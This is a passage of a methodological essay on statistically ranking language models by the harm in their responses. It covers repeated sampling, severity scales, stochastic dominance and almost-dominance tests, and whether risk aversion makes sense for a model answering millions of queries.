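*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case against testing only greedy responses. If a prompt has a chance *q* of producing a harmful response, the chance of at least one in *k* independent responses is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*. A 1% chance becomes about 15% over 16 responses, but a test that checks only the greedy response would record no risk if that response were safe. The paper gives figures for seven models, which it describes as coming from simulations, so they illustrate the argument but are not firm evidence about the models. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has a failure rate of 6% with greedy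 responses and 32% when a prompt fails if any of eight responses is harmful. Repeated sampling raised every model's failure rate but did not change how the models ranked.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) provides better measurements. Larsen gave 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and collected 20 responses to each prompt from each model, using four temperatures and five random seeds. An AI judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the verdict from the full set 92.5% of the time. Larsen recommends one response per prompt for greedy decoding, three at low temperatures and more at high ones.

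At a temperature of 0, the label on Qwen 2.5 7B's responses changed for 81 prompts, and judging errors alone explained at least nine of those changes. The least stable prompts were mostly requests for copyrighted text, while requests about self-harm were very stable. This suggests that models are least consistent when it is unclear whether a response would be harmful at all. A count of unstable prompts could therefore exaggerate the risk of severe harm, though the set contained only 15 prompts about self-harm.

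### From grades to severities

Graders often score severity from 1 to 5. These grades are usually ordinal, meaning that only their order matters. The severities in the example with three models are cardinal, so the sizes of the steps between them matter too. Means, variances and the convexity of a disutility curve all depend on the sizes of the steps, while first-order dominance depends only on the order.

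Suppose a judge gives a grade of 1 to responses that do no harm, 2 to all of Model A's responses and 5 to the severe failures of Models B and C. The results look very different from those for the original severities:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean severity | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Mean grade | 2 | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| Mean of squared severity | 4 | 200 | 150 |
| Mean of squared grade | 4 | 1.48 | 1.36 |

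Squaring the grades still puts A last, even if the developer intends to be risk-averse. The step from grade 1 to grade 2 represents 2 units of harm, and the three steps from 2 to 5 represent 98. The grades compress that difference far too much for squaring to correct. The developer would have to raise them to the fifth power before A came first.

Before averaging, the developer therefore needs to state how grades convert to severities. Grades 1 to 5 might stand for severities of 0, 2, 10, 40 and 100. One way to choose the numbers is to ask people how many responses of one grade would be as bad as a single response of a higher grade. If 50 responses at grade 2 are as bad as one at grade 5, the values could be 2 and 100. Values chosen this way are disutilities because they already reflect how much worse people judge the severe harm to be, so squaring them would count that judgement twice.

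A recent benchmark has a fully stated conversion. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, assigned a cost to a wrong answer on each of 15,000 questions. Half of the questions have answers, and half call for a refusal, for example because they lack necessary information. The researchers derived the costs in three steps:

1. AI judges looked at four questions at a time. They picked the one where a wrong answer would do the most harm to an ordinary adult who relied on it, and the one where it would do the least.
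2. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model for comparisons. It gives each question a positive number, so that the ratio between two numbers matches the odds that judges rank one question above the other.
3. They scaled the numbers so that the median cost was 2, or twice the value of a correct answer. They based this on evidence that people weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains.

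The resulting costs range from 0.07 to 104.7, with a mean of 5.12.

The second step is the most doubtful, because it treats agreement between judges as a measure of how much worse one error is than another. If judges rank one error above another nine times out of ten, the first gets nine times the cost. But judges might agree just as strongly when the first error is only slightly worse, if the difference is obvious. Lei and colleagues checked the costs against the judgements of 25 students on 1,500 of the questions and found a rank correlation of 0.71. That supports the order of the costs but not their sizes, because squaring every cost would leave the correlation unchanged while raising the ratio between the largest and smallest from about 1,500 to more than two million.

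The researchers compared 20 models using a separate penalty for a wrong answer to each question. A correct answer or an appropriate refusal earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost the question's penalty, and an unnecessary refusal lost 2 points. Gemini 3 Flash handled 79% of the questions correctly and Gemini 3.6 Flash 77%, but Gemini 3.6 Flash had the higher utility score. It answered fewer questions, so more of its errors were unnecessary refusals. It would also lead on total points if every wrong answer lost 5.12 points, so this reversal doesn't depend on differences in penalties between questions. A comparison by subject is more relevant. GPT-5.6 Sol had an advantage over Gemini 3.6 Flash in subjects with low penalties, but it lost more from its errors in subjects with high penalties.

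### Sampling error in the tail

A good severity scale is of little use if the test contains too few severe failures. If Model B fails severely on 2% of the prompts that users might send, a random test of 1,000 prompts will usually find between 11 and 29 such failures. Its measured average harm over the worst 5% of prompts could therefore range from 22 to 58, although the true value is 40. Abhishek and colleagues reported tail averages based on about 45 prompts each, so an error in grading one of those prompts changes the tail average about 20 times as much as it changes the overall mean.

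Comparing models is harder still. Models B and C differ by five severe failures in 1,000 prompts. If the developer had tested them on separate random sets of prompts, the standard error of that difference would be about six, so chance could easily explain it. Each set would need about 5,300 prompts for a difference of half a percentage point to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance.

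Giving both models the same prompts makes it easier to tell which is better. If C's 15 failures are all on prompts where B also fails, the models differ on only five prompts, and C does better on all five. If the models were equally good, one of them would come out ahead on all five one time in 16. That is weak evidence, but much stronger than a comparison using separate sets of prompts. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, where comparing models question by question and averaging over repeated responses reduces the smallest reliably detectable difference from 11 percentage points to between 2 and 4.

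If Model A shows no severe failures on 1,000 random prompts, the developer can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 0.3%. At that rate, with a harm of 100 for each failure, A's mean squared harm would be 34 instead of 4. That is well below C's 150, so a developer who squares harms could still choose A.

### Errors that a convex curve magnifies

Even when scoring errors average to zero, a convex disutility curve makes a model with noisy scores look more harmful than it is. Suppose a judge scores Model A's responses as 0 half the time and 4 half the time, when the true harm is always 2. The mean is still 2, but the mean of the squares is 8 instead of 4. With squaring, this bias equals the variance of the errors. If the developer averaged the scores of four judges with independent errors of this size before squaring, the mean of the squares would fall to 5. Averaging would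 not remove errors that the judges share.

The same bias affects estimates of the chance of harm. For the even and uneven models, the developer might want the mean of the squared chances, which is the probability that two responses to the same random prompt are both harmful. Suppose the developer estimates each prompt's chance of harm from a number of responses, squares the estimate and averages over prompts. The expected results are:

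| Responses per prompt | Even model | Uneven model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0200 | 0.0200 |
| 10 | 0.0024 | 0.0200 |
| 100 | 0.0006 | 0.0200 |
| True value | 0.0004 | 0.0200 |

With one response per prompt, the models look identical. With ten, the figure for the model with evenly spread harm is still about six times too high. The developer can avoid this bias by collecting pairs of responses to the same prompt and counting how often both are harmful.

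Averaging over responses can also hide real harm. Suppose 2% of a model's responses to every prompt have a harm of 100 and the rest have none. Its average harm is 2 on every prompt, so averaging before squaring gives 4, as for Model A. But users receive individual responses, and squaring the harm of each response before averaging gives 200, as for Model B. The developer should therefore average repeated grades of the same response, to reduce the judge's errors, but apply the disutility curve to each response before averaging over different responses.

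## Ranking models by stochastic dominance, and when no ranking results

A developer who has measured the harm of each response still has to choose a disutility curve, and people disagree about how sharply it should bend. But if one model does better than the others under every proposed curve, the developer can pick that model without settling on a curve. Tests of stochastic dominance find such cases by comparing the models' whole distributions of harm.

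### First-order dominance

One model first-order dominates another if, at every level of harm *t*, it has no larger a share of prompts with harm above *t*, and at some level it has a smaller share. The shares for the three models are:

| Share of prompts with harm above *t* | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| *t* from 0 to just under 2 | 100% | 2% | 1.5% |
| *t* from 2 to just under 100 | 0% | 2% | 1.5% |

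At every harm level below 100, C has a smaller share of responses above that level than B does, so C dominates B. First-order dominance does not rank A against B or C, because all of A's responses do more harm than 1 but none does more than 50.

Everyone who prefers less harm agrees with a first-order ranking. Nitsure and colleagues use an equivalent definition, on which the dominating model is at least as good at every position when each model's responses are sorted from worst to best. C's 15 worst responses are as bad as B's, its next five are better, and the rest are the same. Any disutility function that rises with harm therefore gives C the lower total.

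*Exceeding Expectations* (2018), which defends first-order dominance as a complete theory of rational choice, describes the rule against choosing a dominated option as almost entirely uncontroversial. Rank-dependent and risk-weighted utility theories depart from expected utility theory by letting people give outcomes extra weight for being among the worst, but they still obey this rule. A developer can therefore reject B without deciding between these theories.

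C can rank above B and still be worse on some prompts, because dominance does not depend on which users are harmed. C's 15 failures could all be on prompts that B answers safely, in which case the users who send those prompts would be worse off with C.

### Second-order dominance

To account for risk aversion, the developer can count only the harm above a threshold. At a threshold of *t*, a response with harm *h* has an excess of *h* − *t*, or zero if *h* is below *t*. One model second-order dominates another if its average excess is lower at one or more thresholds and higher at none.

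| Threshold *t* | A's average excess | B's average excess | C's average excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.99 | 1.4925 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.98 | 1.485 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.96 | 1.47 |
| 50 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |

A and B have the same average excess at a threshold of 0, and A's is lower at every other threshold below 100. A therefore dominates B.

Actuaries call this ordering the stop-loss order, because the average excess is also the expected payout of insurance that covers losses above *t*. Baíllo, Cárcamo and Mora-Corral (2024), in *Tests for almost stochastic dominance*, point out that risk theory associates the same ordering with risk seekers. This is because the quantity there is a gain instead of a harm, and someone who especially likes large gains uses the same curves as someone who especially dislikes large harms.

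The average excess decides the matter for every risk-averse developer because any smooth convex disutility is a weighted sum of excesses:

*d*(*h*) = *d*(0) + *d*′(0) × *h* + ∫ *d*″(*t*) × max(*h* − *t*, 0) d*t*

Here *d*′(0) is the slope of the curve at zero and *d*″(*t*) measures how sharply it bends at *t*. Neither is negative if the developer prefers less harm and is risk-averse or risk-neutral. Averaging over prompts turns *h* into the mean harm and each max(*h* − *t*, 0) into an average excess. So if one model's average excess is no higher than another's at every threshold, its expected disutility is no higher either. Conversely, if its average excess is higher at even one threshold, a risk-averse developer who cares only about harm above that threshold will prefer the other model.

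When two models have the same mean harm, second-order dominance coincides with Rothschild and Stiglitz's definition of "less spread-out", so a series of mean-preserving spreads turns the better model's distribution into the dominated one's, just as a single spread turns A into B. If the means differ, the dominated model's distribution is the better one's with some harm and some spread added.

### Why A and C have no ranking

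The excess curves for A and C cross. For thresholds below 2, A's average excess is 2 − *t* and C's is 0.015 × (100 − *t*), and these are equal when *t* is about 0.51. Below that point C does better, and above it A does. A risk-neutral developer prefers C. A developer who ignores harm up to 1 and counts every unit above 1 equally prefers A. Second-order dominance requires both to agree, so it doesn't rank A and C.

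An equivalent test, which Nitsure and colleagues use, compares each model's average harm on its worst prompts, for every possible share of prompts. A's average is 2 at every share. C's is 100 on its worst 1.5% of prompts, falls to 2 when the share reaches 75%, and is 1.5 over all prompts. A therefore has the lower average at any share below 75%.

This failure reflects a general limit. At a threshold of 0, the average excess is the mean, so the dominating model cannot have the higher mean. At a threshold equal to the other model's worst harm, the other model's average excess is zero, so the dominating model's must also be zero and its worst harm cannot be higher either. Second-order dominance can therefore break a tie between two averages, as it does for A and B, but it can never reverse a ranking by averages. When the model with the lower average has the higher worst harm, second-order dominance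 gives no ranking.

A single prompt is enough to cause this. Suppose a model does no harm on 999 prompts and harm 3 on the last one. Its mean harm is 0.003, less than a six-hundredth of A's, but it doesn't dominate A because its worst harm is 3 and A's is 2.

A lower mean and a milder worst case do not guarantee dominance, so the developer has to check the whole curve. Suppose one model does harm 90 on 2% of prompts and none elsewhere, and another does harm 100 on 1% of prompts and harm 1 on the rest. The first model has the lower mean (1.8 against 1.99) and the milder worst case. But its average excess is higher for every threshold between about 0.2 and 80, so someone who ignores harms of 1 or less would reject it. *Mean-Variance and Expected Utility* (2013) makes the general point that conditions on the mean, variance and other moments of two distributions are necessary for dominance but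 not sufficient.

### Why a lower variance is not enough

Comparing variances is quicker than comparing curves, but in an earlier example a penalty of twice the standard deviation made a less harmful model score worse. A much smaller penalty can do the same. Suppose a developer repairs 2% of Model A's responses, so that it does harm 2 on 98% of prompts and none on the rest. No response is worse than before, so the repaired model first-order dominates A, but the variance rises from 0 to 0.078 and the standard deviation from 0 to 0.28.

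If the developer scores models by their mean harm plus *k* standard deviations, A scores 2 and the repaired model scores 1.96 + 0.28*k*. When *k* exceeds 0.04/0.28, or about 0.14, A has the better score, even though nobody who prefers less harm should choose it. If a share *p* of the responses is repaired, the critical value of *k* is the square root of *p*/(1 − *p*). This shrinks towards zero as *p* does, so for any positive *k*, repairing a small enough share of the responses makes the score worse.

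Some measures of spread avoid the problem. Nitsure and colleagues list several that never contradict second-order dominance when added to the mean with a weight of 1. One, applied to harm, is the average amount by which harm exceeds its mean, counting prompts below the mean as zero. The repaired model's spread on this measure is 0.039, so its total score is just under 2 and it correctly ranks above A.

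Even among models with the same mean, ranking by variance is guaranteed to agree with expected utility only if the utility function is quadratic. For any other concave function, Rothschild and Stiglitz could find distributions with equal means that the two methods rank differently.

### Third-order dominance and rare severe harm

Quadratic utility leaves out a concern that many people have about AI systems, which is a particular aversion to rare severe harm. Compare two models with a mean harm of 7 and a variance of 49:

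- The frequent-harm model does harm 14 on half of the prompts and none on the rest.
- The rare-harm model does harm 6 on 98% of prompts and harm 56 on the other 2%.

A developer who squares harms is indifferent between the frequent-harm and rare-harm models, since both have a mean squared harm of 98. A developer who cubes harms prefers the frequent-harm model, because its mean cubed harm is 1,372, compared with 3,724 for the rare-harm model. Second-order dominance doesn't rank the two models, because a developer who ignores harms up to 6 and counts each further unit equally prefers the rare-harm model instead.

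Third-order dominance considers only people who are prudent as well as risk-averse. In economics, prudence means that the disutility curve bends at least as sharply at high levels of harm as at low ones. Cubing the harm satisfies this condition, and squaring it only just does. A prudent person who must accept some extra uncertainty would rather have it attached to a mild harm than to a severe one.

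One model third-order dominates another if its mean harm is no higher and the average squared excess of its responses is no higher at every threshold. The frequent-harm model passes this test against the rare-harm model, so everyone who is risk-averse and prudent ranks it at least as high. Variance does not always reflect this preference. If the developer cut the rare harm from 56 to 55 and spread the difference over the other prompts, the rare-harm model would have the lower variance, but cubing the harms would still put it well behind.

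The third-order test needs a separate condition on the mean. Leshno and Levy (2002), in *Preferred by "All" and Preferred by "Most" Decision Makers*, note that for distributions on a bounded range, this condition follows from the rest of the test at first and second order but not at third. A's average squared excess is lower than C's at every threshold below 100, beginning with 4 against 150 at a threshold of 0, but the condition on the mean leaves the two models unranked. Without it, A would dominate C even though risk-neutral developers, whose straight-line disutility also counts as prudent, prefer C.

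### Ordinal scales and several types of harm

On an ordinal scale, only first-order dominance is unaffected by changing the numbers assigned to the grades while keeping their order. With the 1-to-5 grades discussed earlier, A has a higher mean grade than B, so A no longer dominates B at second order, but C still dominates B at first order.

Relabelling the harm scale can also create dominance. A scale that stretches high harms, such as the logarithm of the chance of safety, preserves any existing second-order dominance but may add rankings that only people with some minimum of risk aversion would accept on the original scale.

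Ranking is also difficult when a test covers several types of harm. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) found average safety scores ranging from 52.4% to 86.2%, but no model was consistently among the best in all ten areas tested. A developer can add up the types of harm with weights, but the ranking then depends on the weights chosen. *aiXamine* (2026) compared rankings under six sets of weights for different uses, and four models each came first under at least one set. Among the top 15 models, switching from one set to another reversed 27% of the pairwise orderings on average.

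Comparing models on each type of harm separately can miss a difference in risk, even when no trade-off between types is visible. Suppose two models both cause a privacy harm of 50 on 1% of prompts and a bias harm of 50 on 1% of prompts. In the first model, these are the same prompts, so 1% of its responses do a total harm of 100. In the second, they are different prompts, so 2% of its responses do a total harm of 50. Both models have the same distribution for each type of harm, but a developer who is risk-averse about total harm would prefer the second.

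Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance*, offer a partial remedy. They designed it to compare classifiers over many data sets on several measures of quality. For safety tests, prompts could take the place of the data sets and types of harm the place of the measures. The method works as follows:

1. The developer records when one outcome is at least as good as another on every measure.
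2. For measures with meaningful units, the developer also records when one improvement is at least as large as another.
3. A linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, searches all utility functions consistent with these records for one that disagrees with a proposed ranking.
4. If no such function exists, the ranking stands. A test that repeatedly shuffles the results between the two classifiers then estimates whether chance could explain it.

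An adjustable parameter sets a minimum difference in utility between two outcomes when the records rank one strictly above the other. Raising it excludes utility functions that almost ignore some measure, so more pairs of models can be ranked. Jansen and colleagues deliberately leave the remaining pairs unranked.

The second step needs care because it can commit the developer to risk neutrality. If severity from 0 to 100 is the only measure and the developer records equal steps in severity as equally bad, every disutility function consistent with this record is a straight line. The method then ranks C above A because the developer has assumed risk neutrality. Using units that measure the amount of harm doesn't by itself justify the record, since a risk-averse developer may accept the units and still give more weight to steps higher on the scale.

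### What a sample can establish

A sample of prompts cannot prove a ranking, even when one exists. Baíllo and colleagues explain that, for almost any pair of distributions with a strict ranking, other pairs arbitrarily close to them have none. No finite sample can reliably distinguish the two cases. Statisticians therefore usually test for dominance by assuming it and looking for evidence against it. If they find none, the developer has learned only that the data are compatible with dominance.

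A's dominance over B is especially fragile because it depends on a tie. If B fails severely on exactly 2% of the prompts that users might send, a random set of 1,000 prompts will contain fewer than 20 of these failures nearly half the time. B's measured mean would then be below 2, and A would not dominate B in the data even though it does in the population.

### Almost dominance

Leshno and Levy thought that strict dominance also fails in cases where almost everyone would agree. They give the example of a choice between one dollar for certain and a 99% chance of a million dollars. Neither option dominates, because someone who gains nothing from any money beyond the first dollar would take the certain dollar. They call such a utility function "extreme" and propose a test that excludes it. For harms, the first-order version has three steps:

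1. Plot the share of prompts with harm above *t* for both models, with *t* along the horizontal axis.
2. Measure the area between the curves wherever the proposed winner has the larger share. This area is the violation.
3. Divide the violation by the total area between the curves. If this violation ratio is no more than a chosen limit ε, which must be below 0.5, the proposed winner almost dominates.

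Leshno and Levy proved that a ratio of ε or less means the ranking holds for everyone whose disutility curve is at most 1/ε − 1 times as steep at its steepest point as at its shallowest. For the model that does harm 3 on one prompt in 1,000 and none elsewhere, the violation against A has an area of 0.001 out of a total of 1.999, a ratio of 0.0005. That model is therefore better than A for everyone who counts no unit of harm as more than about 2,000 times as bad as another.

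The result for A and C is far less decisive. A has the larger share between 0 and 2, giving an area of 1.97, and C has the larger share between 2 and 100, giving 1.47. If C is the proposed winner, the ratio is 1.47/3.44, or 0.427. C almost dominates A at that limit, but only for people whose steepest slope is at most 1.34 times their shallowest, who are therefore close to risk neutral. Only the model with the lower mean can almost dominate in this sense, so A could never almost dominate C.

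Setting the limit ε therefore means deciding which attitudes to ignore. Leshno and Levy acknowledge that the limit is subjective and suggest setting it by experiment, for example by finding the ratio at which 95% of subjects make the same choice. If a developer squares harms, the slope of the squared function is zero at zero harm, so the first-order test treats that developer's attitude as extreme whatever the limit, though few people would call squaring extreme.

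The second-order version limits how unevenly the curve bends instead of how unevenly it rises. Leshno and Levy's original theorem about it was wrong, and *Revisiting Almost Second-Degree Stochastic Dominance* (Tzeng, Huang and Shih, 2013) gives a counterexample with money. One option pays 2 with a probability of three quarters and 5 otherwise, and the other pays 3 with a probability of three quarters and 1 otherwise. The original rule ranks the first option higher, with a violation ratio of one fifth, but the paper constructs a utility function that the rule was supposed to cover and that favours the second. The paper's corrected rule uses the area between the average-excess curves, which raises the ratio to three eighths.

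Both versions also require the winner's mean to be at least as good. For A against C, the corrected violation ratio is only 0.0017, because A's excess is higher only at thresholds below 0.51. But A's mean is worse, so A does not almost dominate C. The requirement on the mean thus protects people who are close to risk-neutral.

Later papers extend this idea. *Almost Dominance* (2023) defines a coefficient that gives the smallest workable limit at any order of dominance. *Almost Stochastic Dominance for Most Risk-Averse Decision Makers* proposes a second-order rule that excludes extremely risk-averse people, whom earlier second-order rules include. *Meyer risk measures* (2025) gives examples in which extreme risk aversion prevents a ranking and others in which too little risk aversion does, and discusses orders between the first and the second. Both problems arise with models A and C, because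 nearly risk-neutral people prevent a ranking in A's favour and very risk-averse people prevent one in C's.

### Relative tests

Nitsure and colleagues adapted almost dominance to rank many language models at once. Their second-order test has five steps:

1. For each model, sort the scores from worst to best and plot the running total.
2. For each pair of models, square the gap between the two curves at every point. The violation ratio is the sum of the squared gaps where the proposed winner is behind, divided by the sum of all the squared gaps.
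3. Average each model's ratios against all of its rivals. The model with the lowest average ranks first, so no limit ε is necessary.
4. Resample the scores, 1,000 times in their experiments, to estimate how much these averages vary by chance. Then test each pair at a significance level divided by the number of pairs, which guards against false positives from making many comparisons.
5. Rank the models by how many of these tests they win.

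In the example, A has a ratio of 0 against B and 0.037 against C, an average of about 0.02. C has 0 against B and 0.963 against A, an average of 0.48. B has a ratio of 1 against both. Leaving significance aside, the order is A, C, B.

So A beats C, even though A does more harm on average. The reason is that this version has no separate condition on the mean. Strict second-order dominance implies a mean at least as good, because the final point of the running total is the total harm. Once the test tolerates small violations, it can tolerate one at that final point. The general definition that Baíllo and colleagues use also leaves out the condition. The table compares the different rules:

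| Rule | Violation ratio, A over C | Violation ratio, C over A | Ranking with a limit just below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order, areas (Leshno and Levy) | 0.573 | 0.427 | C above A |
| First-order, squared gaps (Nitsure and colleagues) | 0.027 | 0.973 | A above C |
| Second-order, areas with condition on the mean (Tzeng and colleagues) | 0.002 | 0.998 | None |
| Second-order, areas without the condition (Baíllo and colleagues) | 0.002 | 0.998 | A above C |
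| Second-order, squared gaps (Nitsure and colleagues) | 0.037 | 0.963 | A above C |

A's ratio of 0.037 is small by the field's standards. The strictest nonzero limit Nitsure and colleagues used in their fixed-limit tests was 0.08.

The two first-order rules disagree only because one of them squares the gaps. At the 15 positions where C is worse than A, the gap is 98, and at the other 985 it is 2. Each large gap is 49 times the size of a small one, but squaring makes it count 2,401 times as much. A would beat even a model with a single severe failure in 1,000 prompts and no other harm, with a ratio of 0.29, although that model does a twentieth of A's total harm. This relaxed form of first-order dominance therefore assumes a very cautious attitude to risk, whereas the strict form assumes none.

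The second-order rule is milder. It would rank A above a model with 11 severe failures in 1,000 prompts but below one with 10. This roughly amounts to treating a harm of 100 as 100 times as bad as a harm of 2. A developer might well defend that judgement, but someone told only that A "almost dominates" C would not know that the result depends on it.

Converting the scores before the test can reverse the result. Before running their test on several metrics, Nitsure and colleagues replace each score with the share of all the models' scores that are no better than it. If a developer did this with the severities of A and C, no harm would become 1, a harm of 2 would become about 0.51, and a harm of 100 would become about 0.01. The step from 0 to 2 would be about as large as the step from 2 to 100, so C would rank far above A. The conversion makes different metrics comparable, but it discards information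 about how severe the worst harms are.

The significance tests also need care, because the theorems behind them assume smooth distributions, whereas harm scores often have a large spike at zero. The published algorithm resamples each model's scores separately, which loses the precision gained by testing both models on the same prompts, though the researchers also give a version of the theorem for paired data. The ratio can also vary a lot between samples. If the test set contained 11 of C's severe failures instead of 15, A's second-order ratio would rise from 0.037 to 0.36.

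Baíllo and colleagues developed tests that can provide positive evidence of almost dominance, and methods for computing a confidence interval for the smallest limit at which it holds. This interval gives a developer more information than a rank does. They observe that at a limit of 0.5, one model in every pair almost dominates the other. A test that uses this limit therefore always produces a winner and cannot return a result of no ranking.

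### Stating the minimum risk aversion

A developer who wants to rank A and C can explicitly restrict the range of risk attitudes considered. Leshno and Levy describe earlier work by Meyer, who put bounds on risk aversion itself. In a simple version of this approach, the developer chooses a reference curve, converts each harm to its disutility on that curve, and tests the converted scores for second-order dominance. If one model dominates, everyone at least as risk-averse as the reference curve implies will rank it at least as high as the other.

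With squaring as the reference curve, A scores 4 on every prompt, while C scores 10,000 on 1.5% of prompts and 0 on the rest. A now has the lower mean, 4 against 150, and its average excess is lower at every threshold below 10,000, so A dominates C for everyone whose disutility curves at least as sharply as a square. A gentler reference curve would give the same result, down to the break-even curvature at which A and C have equal means. Risk-neutral developers still prefer C, and stating the minimum curvature makes it clear that the ranking doesn't apply to them.

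## Whether spread across prompts is a risk when a model answers millions of people

Neither A nor C dominates the other, but choosing between them may not require an attitude to risk. Attitudes to risk concern uncertain outcomes, and a developer who releases a model to millions of people may be uncertain about very little. If C fails severely on 1.5% of queries, the developer can predict the total harm from a million queries quite precisely, without knowing which users will suffer it.

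### From one query to a million

Suppose each query is equally likely to be any of the 1,000 test prompts, regardless of what other users ask. For one query, A does harm 2 for certain. C is a gamble with a variance of 0.015 × 0.985 × 100², or 147.75, which gives the standard deviation of about 12.2 found earlier.

Over *n* independent queries, the means add up and so do the variances, so C's total harm has a mean of 1.5*n* and a standard deviation of 12.2 times the square root of *n*. For a million queries, the mean is 1.5 million and the standard deviation is about 12,000. A's total is exactly 2 million, which is 41 standard deviations above C's mean. C would have to fail severely more than 20,000 times, instead of the expected 15,000, to do more harm than A, and the probability of that is less than 10^-300.

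For 100 queries, A's total is 200, so C does more harm if it fails severely at least three times. The chance of that is 19.0%, since the binomial formula gives 22.1% for no severe failures, 33.6% for one and 25.3% for two.

| Queries | A's total harm | C's expected total | Standard deviation of C's total | Chance that C does more harm than A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 12.2 | 1.5% |
| 100 | 200 | 150 | 122 | 19% |
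| 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,500 | 384 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 15,000 | 1,216 | 0.004% |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 1,500,000 | 12,155 | Effectively 0 |

A large number of queries weakens only one of the two reasons for preferring A. It leaves almost no spread in the total, so a developer who simply dislikes spread has less reason to prefer A. This doesn't affect a developer who thinks severe harms are disproportionately bad. If that developer squares the harm of each response, a million queries give a total of 4 million for A and about 150 million for C, and the ratio between them is the same at any number of queries.

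If the total harm is squared instead, the ranking depends on the number of queries. For *n* queries, the expected square is 4*n*² for A and 2.25*n*² + 147.75*n* for C, so A does better up to 84 queries and C from 85 onwards. A developer who calls a disutility curve "risk-averse" therefore needs to say whether it applies to each response or to the total.

### Whose choice it is

Thoma describes a difficulty of this kind, the moral proxy problem, for machines that act on people's behalf, such as self-driving cars and robot nurses. A machine might act for "low-level" agents, meaning its individual users or the people whose decisions it takes over, or for "high-level" agents, such as designers and regulators, who control many machines at once. The two groups face different choices even when they agree about how bad each outcome is.

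In Thoma's example, a rescue centre can save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. A human coordinator who faces this choice once may reasonably save the one. Thoma thinks the cautious choice is even easier to defend if the chance of saving three is only 34%, although the gamble still saves slightly more people on average. But suppose a designer must choose one rule for 100 independent cases of the 50% version. The cautious rule saves 100 people, while always gambling saves 150 on average. Thoma puts the chance that gambling saves fewer than 100 at under 0.5%, and the binomial formula gives about 0.04%.

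In a second case, a self-driving car approaches a person stumbling at the roadside. Staying in its lane carries a 0.3% chance of killing that person. Changing lanes carries a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills two people in another car. Many drivers would stay in lane to rule out killing two people, even though this means 0.003 expected deaths instead of 0.002. Over 100,000 independent cases, the expected death toll is 300 for staying in lane and 200 for changing lanes, with only a 0.7% chance that changing lanes kills more than 250.

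Thoma concludes that a machine acting for individual users may sometimes need to be risk-averse, while one acting for designers or regulators should be risk-neutral in each case, because risk neutrality almost certainly turns out better overall. By this reasoning, a user who sends one query may reasonably want A, while a developer who is responsible for a million queries has a strong reason to release C.

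The contrast is less sharp for language models than for rescue centres, because one person may send thousands of queries. Thoma notes that people who face the same risk very often may also have reason to be risk-neutral about each instance. Someone who sends ten independent queries a day for a year has less than a 1% chance of suffering more total harm from C than from A. However, this comparison adds up harms to one person, and some harms are so severe that avoiding slight ones, no matter how many, would not make up for them.

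### Samuelson's bet

The rescue case has the same structure as a bet that the economist Paul Samuelson offered colleagues over lunch. They would win $200 or lose $100 on the toss of a coin (Samuelson 1963, *Risk and Uncertainty*). One colleague refused a single toss but offered to take 100, because the law of averages would then make a gain almost certain. In the rescue case, the gamble saves either two more lives than the certain rescue or one fewer, with equal probability. In both cases, a gambler who plays 100 rounds ends up behind only if they win 33 or fewer.

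Samuelson thought the colleague had made a mistake, and proved a theorem to show it. If someone who maximises expected utility would refuse a bet at every level of wealth that a series of such bets could lead to, they must refuse the whole series. The proof works backwards from the last toss. Whatever happened in the first 99 tosses, the person would rather skip the last one, so 100 tosses are worse than 99. By the same reasoning, 99 are worse than 98, and so on down to none.

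The theorem depends on the person refusing the bet at every level of wealth, and Samuelson warned against applying it more widely. Someone who squares total harm does not meet this condition, because they prefer C to A for the next query once total harm has passed 146. They can therefore prefer C for a long series of queries. Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, showed that accepting a long series of good bets is consistent with expected utility theory and quite common.

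An exponential disutility of total harm meets the condition. Someone whose disutility is *e* to the power (*k* × total harm) prefers A for a single query, and so for any number of queries, when *k* is above about 0.0056. But at that value, the weight given to one more unit of harm is multiplied by 1.75 for every 100 units already done. After 15 severe failures, one more unit would count over 4,000 times as much as the first. Rejecting C on these grounds for a million independent queries therefore requires an extraordinary view about total harm.

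Samuelson also distinguished between adding risks and subdividing them. An insurer that covers twice as many ships doubles its largest possible loss. The insurer makes each owner safer only if it also spreads the losses over more owners. The colleague should have asked to subdivide his bet into 100 tosses at $2 against $1. A developer who goes from one query to a million adds risks, since the standard deviation of C's total rises a thousandfold. C becomes attractive because its expected advantage over A grows a millionfold.

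In the abstract of an earlier talk, Thoma points out that under expected utility theory it is inconsistent to be cautious about small gambles and bold about large bundles of them, but that the theory does not identify which attitude should change. In the moral proxy problem, two different agents hold these attitudes, so neither agent is inconsistent. Philosophers also disagree about whether theories that allow more risk aversion than expected utility theory recommend different choices over a long series of gambles. Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, argues that, under common assumptions about planning, Buchak's risk-weighted theory recommends approximately the same choices as expected utility theory. Wilkinson (2021), in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, replies that such arguments do not defeat these theories.

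### Why the problem is hard to settle

Thoma sees drawbacks in both answers. Users are closer to the harm than designers are, and may feel responsible for what their machines do. Reasonable people also disagree about risk, which is a reason for governments and companies to let each person choose. But if machines match their users' caution, more people will almost certainly die.

The main argument for the high-level answer is that designers make the compound choice, since one decision about a machine's programming settles thousands of cases. Luck also partly determines which users' cars end up in dangerous situations, so it seems unfair to hold only the unlucky users responsible. But with a high-level answer, machines will make choices that thoughtful people in the same situation would reject. Companies and regulators will also control decisions that individuals used to make.

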